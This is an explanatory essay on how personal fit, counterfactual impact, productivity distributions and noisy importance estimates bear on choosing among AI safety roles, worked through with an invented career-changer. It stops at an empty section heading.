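# Personal fit and comparative advantage in choosing an AI safety role

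## What is personal fit, and how does it enter a career decision?

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and it includes technical research, policy and the jobs that support them. One of the main considerations in choosing among these roles is personal fit, which is how well a person can expect to perform in a role over time, compared with the typical person in it. The term comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers, as does much of the vocabulary in this area. Its staff have not always used these terms in quite the same way.

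Daily work differs a lot between AI safety roles. Empirical researchers and engineers write a lot of code and test existing AI models, while theorists prove theorems and reason about systems that don't exist yet. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* describes two roles within both kinds of work. A research lead proposes projects and manages a team, and a contributor carries out the research. Policy people advise governments, from inside or from a think tank, and security specialists try to stop spies and criminals from stealing powerful models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, lists both jobs in *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (2023). In operations, 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* covers the chief operating officer, who sets up hiring, pay and management, and the programme manager, who plans and runs an event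 or training programme. Communicators make podcasts and videos for large audiences. Field-builders run the spaces and events where newcomers meet people and hear of openings, and grantmakers decide which projects get money. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives examples of all three.

### Importance multiplied by fit

Role importance is the good that one more typical person would do in a role. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, combined it with fit in a 2021 article, *Personal fit*. In the terms used here, his formula is:

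expected impact = role importance × personal fit

A fit of 1 means the person would do as well as the typical person in the job, 2 means twice as well, and 0.5 means half as well. 80,000 Hours no longer updates that article, but *How to find the right career for you*, part of its current career guide, still uses the multiplication.

In an invented example, Dana has managed projects at a growing software company for ten years, codes a little, and has offers for a research post and a programme manager's post. A typical person would do 10 units of good a year in the research post and 6 in the programme manager's post. (The units are arbitrary and only the ratio matters.) Dana would be a poor researcher, at 0.4 of the typical output, and a good programme manager, at 1.3. Dana would therefore do 10 × 0.4 = 4 units of good a year in research and 6 × 1.3 = 7.8 in programme management, almost twice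 as much, even though research is the more important role.

This result would reverse even if Dana were a slightly below-average researcher. The two jobs tie when her research fit is 0.78, so at 0.85 she would do more good in research than as a strong programme manager. The formula favours the job with the better fit only when the ratio between the two fits is larger than the ratio between the two importances. Dana's actual fits meet this condition because they differ by a factor of more than three, while the importances differ by a factor of less than two.

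80,000 Hours goes further and would never recommend a high-impact job to someone who would be bad at it. That "never" doesn't follow from the multiplication. If the research post were worth 60 units instead of 10, Dana should take it even at a fit of 0.4. The stronger advice needs other premises, and some of them are plausible: people rarely stay for years in work they dislike, and a weak hire may keep out a strong one. The formula also can't go below zero, though a bad enough hire can leave an organisation worse off than if it had hired no one.

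Karnofsky reaches similar advice by different reasoning. He thinks it is better to build skills outside the field for a while, if necessary, than to rush into an AI job that is a mediocre fit. Those skills are part of career capital, which is whatever puts a person in a better position to do good later. In 80,000 Hours' *Career capital*, Todd divides it into five parts: skills, connections, credentials, character, and "runway", which is how long someone could live comfortably with no income. He writes in his 2021 article that fit also multiplies career capital, because people who do well in a job gain a better reputation and better contacts.

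Building career capital takes time, and Todd gives a rough calculation of when it is worthwhile. Someone with only five years to be useful could spend the first year training and then be 30% more productive for the other four. That gives 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 years' worth of work, slightly more than the 5 they would do without training. Todd adds that anyone who expects AI to change everything within about five years should need a stronger reason to delay useful work.

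### What would have happened otherwise

Dana's calculation leaves out the counterfactual, which is what would happen if she didn't take the job, including who might take it instead. Role importance counts the good that one *more* person would do, so multiplying it by fit gives her true contribution only if nobody would do the work without her. 80,000 Hours used to explain this with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. She seems to have saved 100 lives, but if she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have held her post and operated on many of the same patients.

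Suppose a typical researcher would take the research post if Dana turned it down. That person would do 10 units of good and Dana would do 4, so she makes things worse by 6 units if she accepts. The loss is smaller if the displaced researcher finds other useful work. For the programme manager's post, suppose the runner-up has a fit of 0.9 and would do 5.4 units of good. Dana then adds 2.4. If there is no acceptable runner-up and the post stays empty, she adds the full 7.8, more than three times as much, even though her own fit is the same.

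People disagree about which of the two cases is normal. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), assumes that in most situations the next-best candidate would do the job, probably with similar values and skills. 80,000 Hours based much of its early advice on that idea but backed away from it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), arguing that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often finds no suitable substitute and leaves the post empty.

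Both are probably right, but about different jobs. A popular entry-level post with many good applicants looks like the surgeon's case. Senior management in AI safety looks more like the empty post, because in two surveys that 80,000 Hours cites, organisations named senior management and operations as the positions they most struggled to fill. One expert there found good programme managers much harder to find than researchers, because fewer candidates want the work. That is one person's impression, but it bears on whether Dana adds 2.4 or 7.8.

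So someone in Dana's position has to estimate how important each role is, how well she would do in it, and what other people will do if she takes it or leaves it. The third estimate involves more than what the runner-up for a single job would do. Personal fit measures absolute advantage, or how much better someone is at a task than the others who could do it. The Forum's entry *Personal fit* points out that when people can coordinate, someone can still help the whole group most in a job where their personal fit is lower, which is the idea of comparative advantage.

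### Better than whom?

A fit of 1.3 is meaningful only if we know whose output it multiplies. Imagine that Dana codes better than 95 in 100 adults. Among applicants for the research post, she might be in the middle, since few people who can't code apply. Among the people who already work there, she could be near the bottom, because the employer picked the best applicants. Of these three comparisons, the first is the one her friends are most likely to have told her.

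In the formula, fit has to be measured against people in the job. Role importance is the good that a typical person *in the role* would do, so multiplying it by fit is meaningless unless fit is a multiple of that same person's output. Someone who measures fit against the general public will overrate every skilled job, especially those whose holders most outperform the public.

Estimating the counterfactual requires another baseline, the next-best candidate. A footnote to 80,000 Hours' 2021 article defines fit as a person's long-term productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. The current guide instead compares the person with the typical person in the field. The two definitions give much the same number when the people likely to take a job resemble those who already hold it. They differ when, for example, an organisation can no longer hire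 people as good as the ones it started with. Dana could then be less productive than her colleagues and still be the best person available.

Todd gives an example of how to move from one baseline to another. Suppose that about half of a graduate class goes on to an academic career and that a student is in the top quarter of the class. If the better half continues, the top quarter of the class makes up the top half of the new academics, so the student should expect to be better than the typical academic but not a star. Todd notes that the student's real prospects are a little worse, because some of their good results were probably due to luck, which doesn't carry over.

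Whether fit is measured against the "average" or the "typical" person matters in a field where a few people produce much of the output, because those few pull the average well above the median. A researcher at the median then has a fit of 1 relative to the typical colleague but below 1 relative to the average. Both definitions concern long-run performance, and the current guide adds the condition "if you work at it", so a beginner's present level is only evidence about fit. 80,000 Hours suggests looking at how fast someone improves compared with others of similar experience, which it thinks is probably a better predictor than their present level.

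### How to read a correlation

People can't look up their fit in advance, but they have signals, such as grades or an interviewer's opinion. Psychologists report how closely a signal tracks later performance as a correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1. An r of 0 means that one measure is no guide to the other, an r of 1 means that the two rise in perfect step, and a negative r means that one tends to fall as the other rises. To calculate r, psychologists express each person's two scores as distances above or below the average, in units of the usual spread, then multiply the two distances and average the products over everyone.

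That number is hard to picture, as Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, observe, and they recommend turning it into a probability. The psychologist William Dunlap had worked out one way in 1994. Pick two people at random. If both measures follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the chance that the person who scores higher on one is also higher on the other is

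1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from geometry. We can plot each pair of people as a point, with their difference on the first measure on the horizontal axis and their difference on the second on the vertical axis. When r is 0, the points form a round cloud, and half of them fall in the two quadrants where the same person is ahead on both measures. A positive correlation stretches the cloud along the diagonal. Rescaling the cloud to make it round again widens each of those two quadrants from 90 degrees to 90 plus the arcsine of r. For r = 0.3, the arcsine is about 17.5 degrees, so together they cover about 215 of 360 degrees, or 60%.

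Karl Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, worked out the chance for a range of correlations, including these:

| Correlation (r) | Chance that the higher scorer on one measure is also higher on the other |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

The usual example is height. In Karl Pearson's data from 1896, the heights of fathers and sons correlate at 0.4. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's. Most people would agree that height runs in families, but guessing which son is taller from the fathers' heights would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

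Job performance often doesn't follow a bell curve, but the formula can still hold because the probability depends only on who is ahead of whom. It holds if the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, provided that r is the correlation with that logarithm. The choice of baseline also affects the correlation. People who apply for a job have already selected themselves for some suitability, and 80,000 Hours notes that this makes correlations lower among applicants than in the whole population. A weak correlation among applicants can therefore coexist with a strong one in the whole population.

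A signal that correlates with performance at r = 0.3 picks the better of two people only slightly more often than a coin toss would. It is more useful to someone who cares about the chance of being exceptional. Liu and colleagues extend the calculation to any cut-off, and by their method, a person in the top tenth on such a signal has about a 22% chance of being in the top tenth for performance, more than double the 10% chance for someone picked at random. The value of that increase depends on how much more the top tenth achieve than everyone else.

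## How much do people in the same role differ in what they achieve?

Researchers differ enormously in what they achieve, at least on the measures studies have counted. Scientific output follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few cases account for a large share of the total. Personal fit matters more in a job like that than in one where everyone produces about the same amount. Whether this means that only exceptional people should go into research depends on what the studies counted and how much of the difference was luck.

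### Counting papers

The classic evidence dates from 1926, when the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists in an index of their literature and of physicists in a history of physics. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) reports that the number of people with n publications was about 1/n² of the number with one. So for every 100 authors with a single paper, there are 25 with two, 11 with three and 1 with ten. Since the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64, single-paper authors should make up 1/1.64 of the total, or 61%, which is close to the roughly 60% Lotka observed.

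Lotka's rule can't hold for ever-higher numbers of papers, though. Authors with n papers would together contribute n × 1/n² = 1/n to the total, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the average author would have infinitely many papers. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017) point out that Lotka discarded much of the top end of his data and fitted the rest by a method that statisticians now consider unreliable. Zener (1970) plotted the same counts and found that they quickly diverged from the predicted line among the most prolific authors.

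In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, William Shockley (1957) found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others, a far bigger gap than in how fast people run a mile or talk. The logarithm of the publication rate followed a bell curve, which means the rate itself had a lognormal distribution. This distribution tends to appear when many independent factors multiply together, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve.

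An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, lists the eight hurdles Shockley suggested a researcher must clear to publish: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with the journal's changes. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each hurdle will publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much, without having to be a genius at any of them. But a person who is hopeless at even one hurdle will publish almost nothing, however good their ideas are.

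Readers of the post raised a rival explanation, the "Matthew effect", in which early success brings money and attention that lead to more success. These advantages also multiply, and they can make a few people far more productive than the rest even if everyone started out equally able. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the distribution how much of the gap is due to skill.

### A lognormal example

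If researchers' output is lognormal and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.28, the top 10% of researchers produce half of all output, and the bottom half produce 10%. This is because weighting each researcher by their output shifts the bell curve of log output to the right by 1.28 standard deviations without changing its shape. The 90th percentile of researchers is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so it becomes the midpoint of the shifted curve, with half of all output above it. The median researcher is now 1.28 standard deviations below the midpoint, and only 10% of a bell curve's area lies below that point. A researcher at the 90th percentile produces e^(1.28 × 1.28), or about 5, times as much as the median researcher.

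The table compares this with a job in which output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of a quarter of the average. It also compares it with a study, quoted by 80,000 Hours, of leaders in a range of fields.

| | Top 10%'s share of output | Bottom half's share | 90th percentile compared with median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 14% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| Lognormal distribution | 50% | 10% | 5 times |
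| Study quoted by 80,000 Hours | about 50% | about 15% | not given |

The lognormal example matches the study's share for the top tenth but gives the bottom half slightly too little. Changing the standard deviation doesn't fix this, because a lognormal whose bottom half produced 15% would have a top tenth producing only 40%. One likely reason for the mismatch is that counts of this kind often leave out people who contributed nothing. Zener notes that Lotka's data included only authors who had published something. Adding the people who tried and failed would lower the bottom half's measured share.

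In the lognormal example, the average is 2.3 times the median, and about three in four researchers fall below the average. The median researcher's fit, measured against the average, is therefore 0.44.

The heavy tail also makes a weak signal more useful. If a signal correlates with the logarithm of output at r = 0.3, people in the top tenth on that signal will on average produce 85% more than the average researcher. In the normal example, where the signal has the same correlation with output, they will produce only 13% more.

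### How much of the skew comes from the measure?

The broadest survey is *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012), which tested whether a normal curve or a power law (the family that includes Lotka's rule) better fit each of 198 samples, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The power law fit better in 186 of them. For example, among 25,006 agriculture researchers, a normal curve predicted that about 35 would publish ten or more papers in the field's top five journals over nine and a half years, but 460 did. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, a normal curve predicted that 5 would have more than ten nominations, but 64 did.

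In *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) think much of this skew comes from the choice of measure. They list seven conditions a measure must meet to show how performance is distributed. For instance, it should reflect behaviour, cover the full range of performers and of performance, compare similar jobs, and use a fixed period. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations, they show that measures that break one or more of the conditions can produce a large skew, while measures that come closer to meeting them fit a normal curve better.

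Three hypothetical songwriters, Ann, Ben and Cara, show how this can happen. The quality of each one's songs follows a bell curve of the same width, but Ben's average is one standard deviation above Ann's and Cara's is two above. To earn a Grammy nomination, a song must be at least three standard deviations better than Ann's average. About 1 in 740 of Ann's songs are that good, compared with 1 in 44 of Ben's and 1 in 6 of Cara's. Although the three are evenly spaced in skill, Cara gets almost 120 times as many nominations per song as Ann.

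That distorts the picture of how well people work, but it may not mislead someone who is choosing a career for its impact. If only the songs above the bar do any good, then Cara really does achieve almost 120 times as much as Ann. So Beck and colleagues can be right about performance in the sense that matters to personnel psychologists, even if the results people achieve are very unequal.

Some of their objections also apply to results. Career totals mix people who worked for thirty years with people who left after two. O'Boyle and Aguinis partly answered this by looking at single teams in a single season, where a power law still fitted better in 84 of 94 comparisons, though each sample had only 9 to 30 athletes. Chambers (2016) found that managers' ratings fitted a normal curve best, unlike objective measures of the same kind of thing. But employers sometimes tell managers to spread their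 ratings along a bell curve, which is why O'Boyle and Aguinis left out jobs where a supervisor's rating was the only measure.

A better criticism of the 2012 survey is that it considered only two curves. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017) fitted seven curves to 229 samples, including most of the samples from the 2012 survey. A pure power law fit best in only 2% of the samples and a lognormal in 6%. In 75%, the best fit was a curve with an "exponential tail", meaning that the number of people at very high levels of output falls faster than under a power law. In the simplest curve of this type, the top tenth produce 33% of the total, and someone at the 90th percentile produces 3.3 times as much as the median person.

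Those percentages overstate how clearly the data favored one distribution over another. For the agriculture researchers, a lognormal and a power law with a cut-off at the top couldn't be separated on fit alone, and Joo and colleagues chose the latter because it can take fewer shapes. Before they applied tie-breaks like this one, 59% of the samples had no clear best fit. The 5-to-1 gap in the lognormal example is therefore plausible for researchers, but so is a gap nearer 3 to 1.

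### Luck and lasting differences

A person deciding whether to become a researcher needs to know how much of the gap between researchers would persist if they all started again. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) tried to separate lasting differences between scientists from luck, using the careers of 2,887 physicists and scientists in other fields. They measured a paper's impact by how many citations it had ten years after publication.

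Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. When they shuffled the order of each scientist's papers, the timing of the most cited ones looked the same as in the real careers. Most scientists publish their most cited paper early or in mid-career, but only because they publish more papers then. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

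Pure luck can't explain everything, because scientists with one very highly cited paper also tend to do well on their other papers. The model that Sinatra and colleagues settled on is

impact of a paper = Q × p

where p is the potential of the project, drawn at random from the same distribution for everyone, and Q is a number that belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout their career. A big success needs a high Q and a lucky p. Anyone can write a paper that nobody cites.

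They estimate that the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the logarithm is 0.93 for p and 0.21 for Q. The two are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and Q accounts for 0.21/1.14, or 18%, of the variation between single papers, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.43. By Dunlap's formula, if two scientists each write one paper, the one with the higher Q writes the more cited paper only 64% of the time.

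Luck evens out over many papers. For the average logarithm of impact across 20 papers, the variance due to luck falls to 0.93/20, or about 0.05, and Q accounts for 82% of the remaining variance. A single hit or flop from a new researcher is therefore weak evidence about them, but a record of 20 papers is much stronger evidence.

The lasting differences are smaller than the differences in raw totals. By these estimates, a scientist at the 90th percentile for Q gets 1.8 times as many citations per paper as the median scientist. Scientists also differ in how many papers they write, and those with a higher Q write slightly more. Combining citations per paper with the number of papers puts the 90th percentile at about 3 times the median. The main sample includes only scientists who published for at least 20 years, so the gap among everyone who starts a research career is probably wider.

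Later work has supported parts of the model. In *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra found the same random timing among people who make films, music and books, and the Q model again did better than pure chance. Sinatra led the original study, so this isn't an independent check. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) adds that people do their best work in streaks, which can begin at any point in a career, whereas in the Q model their level stays constant for life.

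Other researchers doubt that Q has much to do with talent. Studies of misprints that spread between reference lists suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' lists. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that an improved model of random copying could also produce scientists who are consistently well cited, even if they all had the same ability. As *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) points out, Sinatra and colleagues themselves say that nobody knows how far Q depends on outside factors such as a scientist's education and institution. The equations would be the same even if Q depended entirely on such factors.

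Some evidence from finance suggests that surroundings affect performance. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which star investment analysts tended to drop in the industry rankings after another firm poached them. If a researcher's high Q is partly due to their laboratory, then a newcomer who joins a good team gets some of that benefit, and a researcher who plans to work alone should expect to achieve less than their record suggests.

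### Do citations measure usefulness to AI safety?

Citations probably track a paper's effect on AI safety only loosely. They measure the attention of other authors, and much of the work that reduces risk from AI has a different audience. An evaluation that persuaded a company to delay a dangerous model might never appear in a journal. A paper on a training method could gather thousands of citations because it makes models more capable, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A citation count also can't be negative, even when a paper makes AI less safe. And Sinatra and colleagues had to wait ten years to score each paper, which is too long for a field whose members often expect the decisive events to come sooner.

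It seems likely that a few researchers are far more useful to AI safety than the rest, though they needn't be the most cited. To do useful research, a researcher has to clear most of Shockley's hurdles and also pick a problem that matters for safety, and each added factor widens the spread. None of the studies above compares citations with usefulness, so the size of the gap is a guess.

The evidence for the other roles is even thinner. 80,000 Hours reviewed research on a wide range of jobs and concluded that the best workers in almost any field produce significantly more than the typical worker, and that the gap grows with the complexity of the work. Joo and colleagues' samples roughly fit this pattern. A normal curve fitted best in four of their eight groups of bank tellers and in their group of retail sales staff, while results for call-centre workers and fundraising callers were mixed.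 These are all routine jobs with easily counted output, and none resembles running an AI safety organisation or choosing its grants.

The closest thing to data on managers comes from sport. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted the career wins of coaches and managers in American baseball, basketball and football, and all three samples were heavily skewed. Basketball coaches averaged 183 wins, with a standard deviation of 264. But clubs sack coaches who lose, so career wins partly measure how long someone kept the job.

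Legislators are the nearest equivalent for policy roles, and their results were the least clear, with the power law fitting better in only 31 of 42 samples. The measure was re-election or length of service, which is weak evidence of who changed a law. It also gives a legislator who wins re-election by 1% the same score as one who wins by 25%.

How much people differ in operations work probably depends on the task. Nobody can do much better at payroll than a competent colleague who already pays the staff on time. But a chief operating officer who hires well raises the output of everyone they hire, so chief operating officers could easily differ in their effect as much as researchers do. None of these studies tested that. Differences between researchers are easier to measure because papers can be counted, but that doesn't show that good fit matters less in operations or policy.

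### Should only exceptional people do research?

Shockley, who ran a laboratory, concluded from his figures that a manager who wants the most research per dollar should compete hard for the top people. As the ecologist's post explains, the best researcher might produce ten times as much as the average one but earn 50% to 100% more. The same reasoning applies to an AI safety group with one opening and a senior researcher who has time to supervise one person. In the lognormal example, a hire at the 90th percentile produces as much as five at the median.

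This advice is for employers, and it doesn't carry over to someone choosing a job. If Dana, the invented project manager with two offers, could expect to be a typical researcher, the simple formula would favour research, even if a colleague were doing five times as much good. She needs to compare her own prospects in the two jobs. The colleague matters to that comparison only if Dana would take the colleague's place or use up resources the colleague needs.

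Researchers outside the top tenth produce the other half of the output. In the lognormal example, the people between the median and the 90th percentile account for 40% of the total, and in the study that 80,000 Hours quotes they account for about 35%. A field that tried to accept only the top tenth would lose a great deal of output. It would also lose some of its future top researchers, because nobody can reliably identify them in advance.

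Heavy tails can be a reason for an uncertain person to try research. Suppose someone has good reason to think they would fall somewhere within the range of existing researchers, but has no idea where. If the median researcher does 10 units of good a year, the average is nearly 23, which is also this person's expected impact. They will probably do less than that, and most of the expected value comes from a small chance of doing far more. This argument doesn't apply to someone with clear evidence that they would be below the median.

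The remaining argument that only exceptional people should do AI safety research depends on whether the field has a bar like the one for Grammy nominations. If progress comes from a handful of deep ideas, a solid researcher is in Ann's position and will contribute very little. This is most plausible for theoretical work, where a proof that almost works may be worth nothing. It is much less plausible for empirical work. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour, repeating someone else's experiment or building a tool that a whole team uses can all be useful without being brilliant, and the results add up.

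Solid researchers also don't need all eight of Shockley's abilities themselves. A research lead needs all or nearly all of them, but a contributor on an empirical team can leave choosing the problem and dealing with journals to the lead, and may need only three. If the eight abilities vary equally and independently, and together give the standard deviation of 1.28, then three of them give a standard deviation of 0.78. The 90th-percentile contributor would then do 2.7 times as much as the median contributor, compared with 5 times for leads.

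## How should a role's importance be weighed against fit for it?

If people knew exactly how important each role was and how well they fit it, they could multiply the two and take the role with the highest product. But they have to guess at both, and many people settle one first and use the other as a check.

### Importance first or fit first

Trevor Levin (2022), in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, argued for starting with importance. ("EAs" are effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money.) He suggested listing the things you might be very good at, ordering them by how much good they would do if you were very good at them, and working down the list. Technical research was at the top of his list, and he thought people should try it for a few months unless they had good evidence against it.

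Levin's standard for good evidence was fairly strict. Scoring below 700 on the maths part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, despite studying hard would count, and so would hating a long project because it gave so little feedback, but not thinking of yourself as "a people person". He applied the same standard to himself. He had gone into policy because it interested him, he wrote and talked well, and he was a US citizen, and he decided that these reasons had not been enough to skip trying research.

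80,000 Hours gives fit more weight. It thinks research leads probably have more impact in general than contributors, but that someone's impact in any of these research roles depends mainly on how well the role suits them. Anyone better suited to different work should probably do that instead.

The two rules conflict when the more important role is also the worse fit. Dana, the invented project manager, fits programme management 3.25 times as well as research. If she puts fit first, she will choose programme management however important research is. If she follows Levin, she will start with research and leave only when she has good evidence about her fit. Research is the right starting point for her only if it is more than 3.25 times as important as programme management.

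Which rule generally works better depends on whether roles differ more in importance or in how well they suit a given person, because the factor that varies more usually determines which role is better. The table shows how often each rule picks the better of two roles. The percentages come from Dunlap's formula and assume that the logarithms of importance and fit follow bell curves and are unrelated.

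| Spread of importance compared with spread of fit | More important role is better | Better-fitting role is better |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 65% | 85% |
| Equal | 75% | 75% |
| Twice as large | 85% | 65% |
| Five times as large | 94% | 56% |

Levin assumed that careers differ enormously in importance, an assumption that belongs near the bottom of the table. In his example, adding 0.01% to the world's technical safety research does more good than adding 0.1% to its policy and philosophy work if the research is more than ten times as valuable. 80,000 Hours is comparing roles it already considers promising, so the differences in importance are smaller and fit matters more. Both can be right. Someone choosing between AI safety and an unrelated career should probably start with importance, while someone choosing between two good AI safety jobs should probably start with fit.

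Levin's rule is also easier to defend as advice about what to try than about what to settle on. Suppose Dana doesn't know her research fit but thinks it has a 20% chance of being 1.5 and an 80% chance of being 0.3. Her expected fit is 0.54, so at the original importance of 10 she should expect to do 5.4 units of good a year in research, less than the 7.8 she would do as a programme manager. But she could try research for four months, giving up the 2.6 units she would have done as a programme manager in that time. If her fit turned out to be 1.5, she would gain 7.2 units a year by staying, or 72 over ten years. At a 20% chance, that is an expected gain of 14.4 units. If research were no more important than programme management, the expected gain would be only 2.4 units, less than she would give up, so she should skip the trial. Four months may not be enough to reveal her fit, which would make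 the trial less valuable.

Longer trials sacrifice more impact. Levin guessed that starting a policy career a year late loses 10–20% of its lifetime impact. Benjamin Todd replied with a model in which there is a 5% chance each year that AI makes all later work irrelevant, and a person's productivity grows by 30% a year up to 100 times its starting level. In this model, a year's delay reduces lifetime impact by 6.6%, so a year of exploring is worthwhile if it leads to a path about 7% better.

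### A reversal within a year

In May 2023, eleven months after publishing his post, Levin added a note withdrawing its conclusion. He now thought most people early in their careers should work on AI governance, through research, policy or advocacy. He made exceptions for people with outstanding talent for alignment research (research on making AI systems do what their designers intend) and for people with a very strong fit for something else. He had come to think governance was more tractable than he used to, and alignment research less tractable. He still stood by much of his reasoning, including the advice to pick the most important thing unless there are good reasons to rule it out.

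Someone who followed the original advice by starting a two-year master's degree in machine learning would have been halfway through it when the author changed his mind.

Levin wasn't the only one. According to Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, most people in AI safety thought until about 2023 that a global pause in AI development was unlikely. After ChatGPT got the public's attention, the field rightly put more effort into getting a pause, though Alexander now thinks it has gone too far in that direction. So part of Levin's reversal reflected a change in the world, and he may have been right both before and after it.

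A career choice depends on how important the role will be when the person is good enough to do it well, which may be years away. Whether the estimate was wrong or the world changed makes little difference to that choice. Dana's talent for managing projects probably changes more slowly than opinion about governance. A lead in importance that could disappear within a year is a good reason to apply for a job open now, but a weak reason to begin a five-year PhD. One man's change of mind doesn't show how often such estimates reverse, but it does show that a careful person's ranking can change before a newcomer has finished training.

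### Shrinking a noisy estimate

Even if the world didn't change, the role at the top of someone's list would probably be less important than it looked. A role usually comes top partly because it is important and partly because the person overestimated it. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimiser's curse in 2006. If ten roles are equally important, and someone's estimates of their importance are typically too high or too low by a factor of about three, the role they rank highest will typically look five or six times as important as it is.

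The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average, by more when the estimates are noisier. Suppose that half the variance in the logarithms of the estimates is noise, and that the noise and the true values both follow bell curves. On the logarithmic scale, the best guess for each role is then halfway between its estimate and the average. This halves the logarithmic gap between any two roles, which is the same as taking the square root of the ratio between them. If one role looks 10 times as important as another, the median true ratio is therefore the square root of 10, or about 3.

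That median is still very uncertain. If a typical role's true importance is a factor of about three above or below the average, there is a two-in-three chance that the real ratio is between 1 and 10, and about a one-in-six chance that the role that looked ten times as important is actually less important.

Shrinking the estimate could change Dana's decision. If research looked 10 times as important as programme management, that difference would easily outweigh her 3.25-to-1 advantage in fit as a manager. After shrinking, research is only 3.2 times as important, so the two jobs are almost tied.

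But her estimate of her own fit is noisy too. If half the variance in that estimate is noise, her 3.25-to-1 advantage shrinks to 1.8 to 1, and research is ahead again. Shrinking both factors by the same proportion narrows the gap between the jobs but never changes which one ranks higher. The optimiser's curse is therefore an argument for fit only to the extent that people judge their fit more accurately than they judge importance. This is plausible for someone with ten years' experience of similar work, and much less so for a student who has tried neither job.

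The result also depends on which average the estimates shrink towards. If a careful adviser picked out the jobs Dana is comparing, a moderately high estimate for one of them needs less correction than the same estimate for a job she found through an enthusiastic blog post.

### What the surveys measure

Most published estimates of importance are judgements about how much is at stake, how few people are working on the problem and how much one more person could achieve. Even the number of people is uncertain. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI, while Levin put the number of full-time technical safety researchers that year at 100 to 200.

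Averaging many people's estimates should help. If 25 people each made an estimate as noisy as the one above, and their errors were independent, averaging would remove nearly all the noise. An average ratio of 10 would then need to shrink only to about 9.

David Moss and Willem Sleegers of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 attendees of the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who lead organisations in effective altruism. The attendees rated how valuable it would be to recruit for different skills over the next five years, on a scale from 1 to 7. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8, while philosophical training came lowest, at 3.0. Management, policy expertise and media experience also scored well, ahead of many technical skills.

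These ratings are hard to use in the formula. They concern the whole effective altruism movement, which also works on global health and animal welfare. We also can't assume that a 6.8 is 2.3 times as valuable as a 3.0, because nobody defined how much value a point on the scale represents.

The survey also included questions about money, and the answers do give ratios. Attendees estimated how much money would compensate their organisation for a post staying empty, and the average was $272,222 for a junior post and $1,450,000 for a senior one. By the medians, a senior hire was worth four or five times as much as a junior one. But Moss and Sleegers asked about seniority, not kinds of work, so Dana can't use their figures to judge whether research is more important than programme management.

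The amounts were also very rough. Answers to a single question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, partly because the organisations differ. Attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two wrote afterwards that they felt rushed. One reader noticed that the average value of a typical senior hire to the community, about $7.3 million, was 16 times the amount by which an organisation's first choice beat its second. If each job lasted ten years, that ratio would imply a career of 160 years. Moss replied that comparing a hire with an empty post gives a more reasonable ratio of about five. The reader thought this was the wrong comparison, since the usual alternative is a slightly weaker candidate.

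The errors are unlikely to be independent. The organisers chose that year's attendees with a focus on branding and funding decisions, and people who go to the same meetings tend to hear the same arguments. The attendees still disagreed a lot about how much of the movement's money should go to AI safety, with answers ranging from about 5% to about 45%.

Surveys of AI safety specialists are more relevant to the question but no larger. The organisers of the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum asked 54 AI safety experts which kinds of talent the field most lacked, and 19 replied. In 2024, staff at MATS, a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, held 31 interviews of between 30 minutes and two hours with senior researchers, funders, policy experts and others. Ryan Kidd summarised them in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. A team leader in a long interview can probably say quite accurately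 whom the team needs to hire, but is not the most neutral judge of whether the team's work makes AI safer.

Surveys like these are good enough to show that a role deserves serious consideration, but not that it is ten times as important as another.

### When people disagree about the sign

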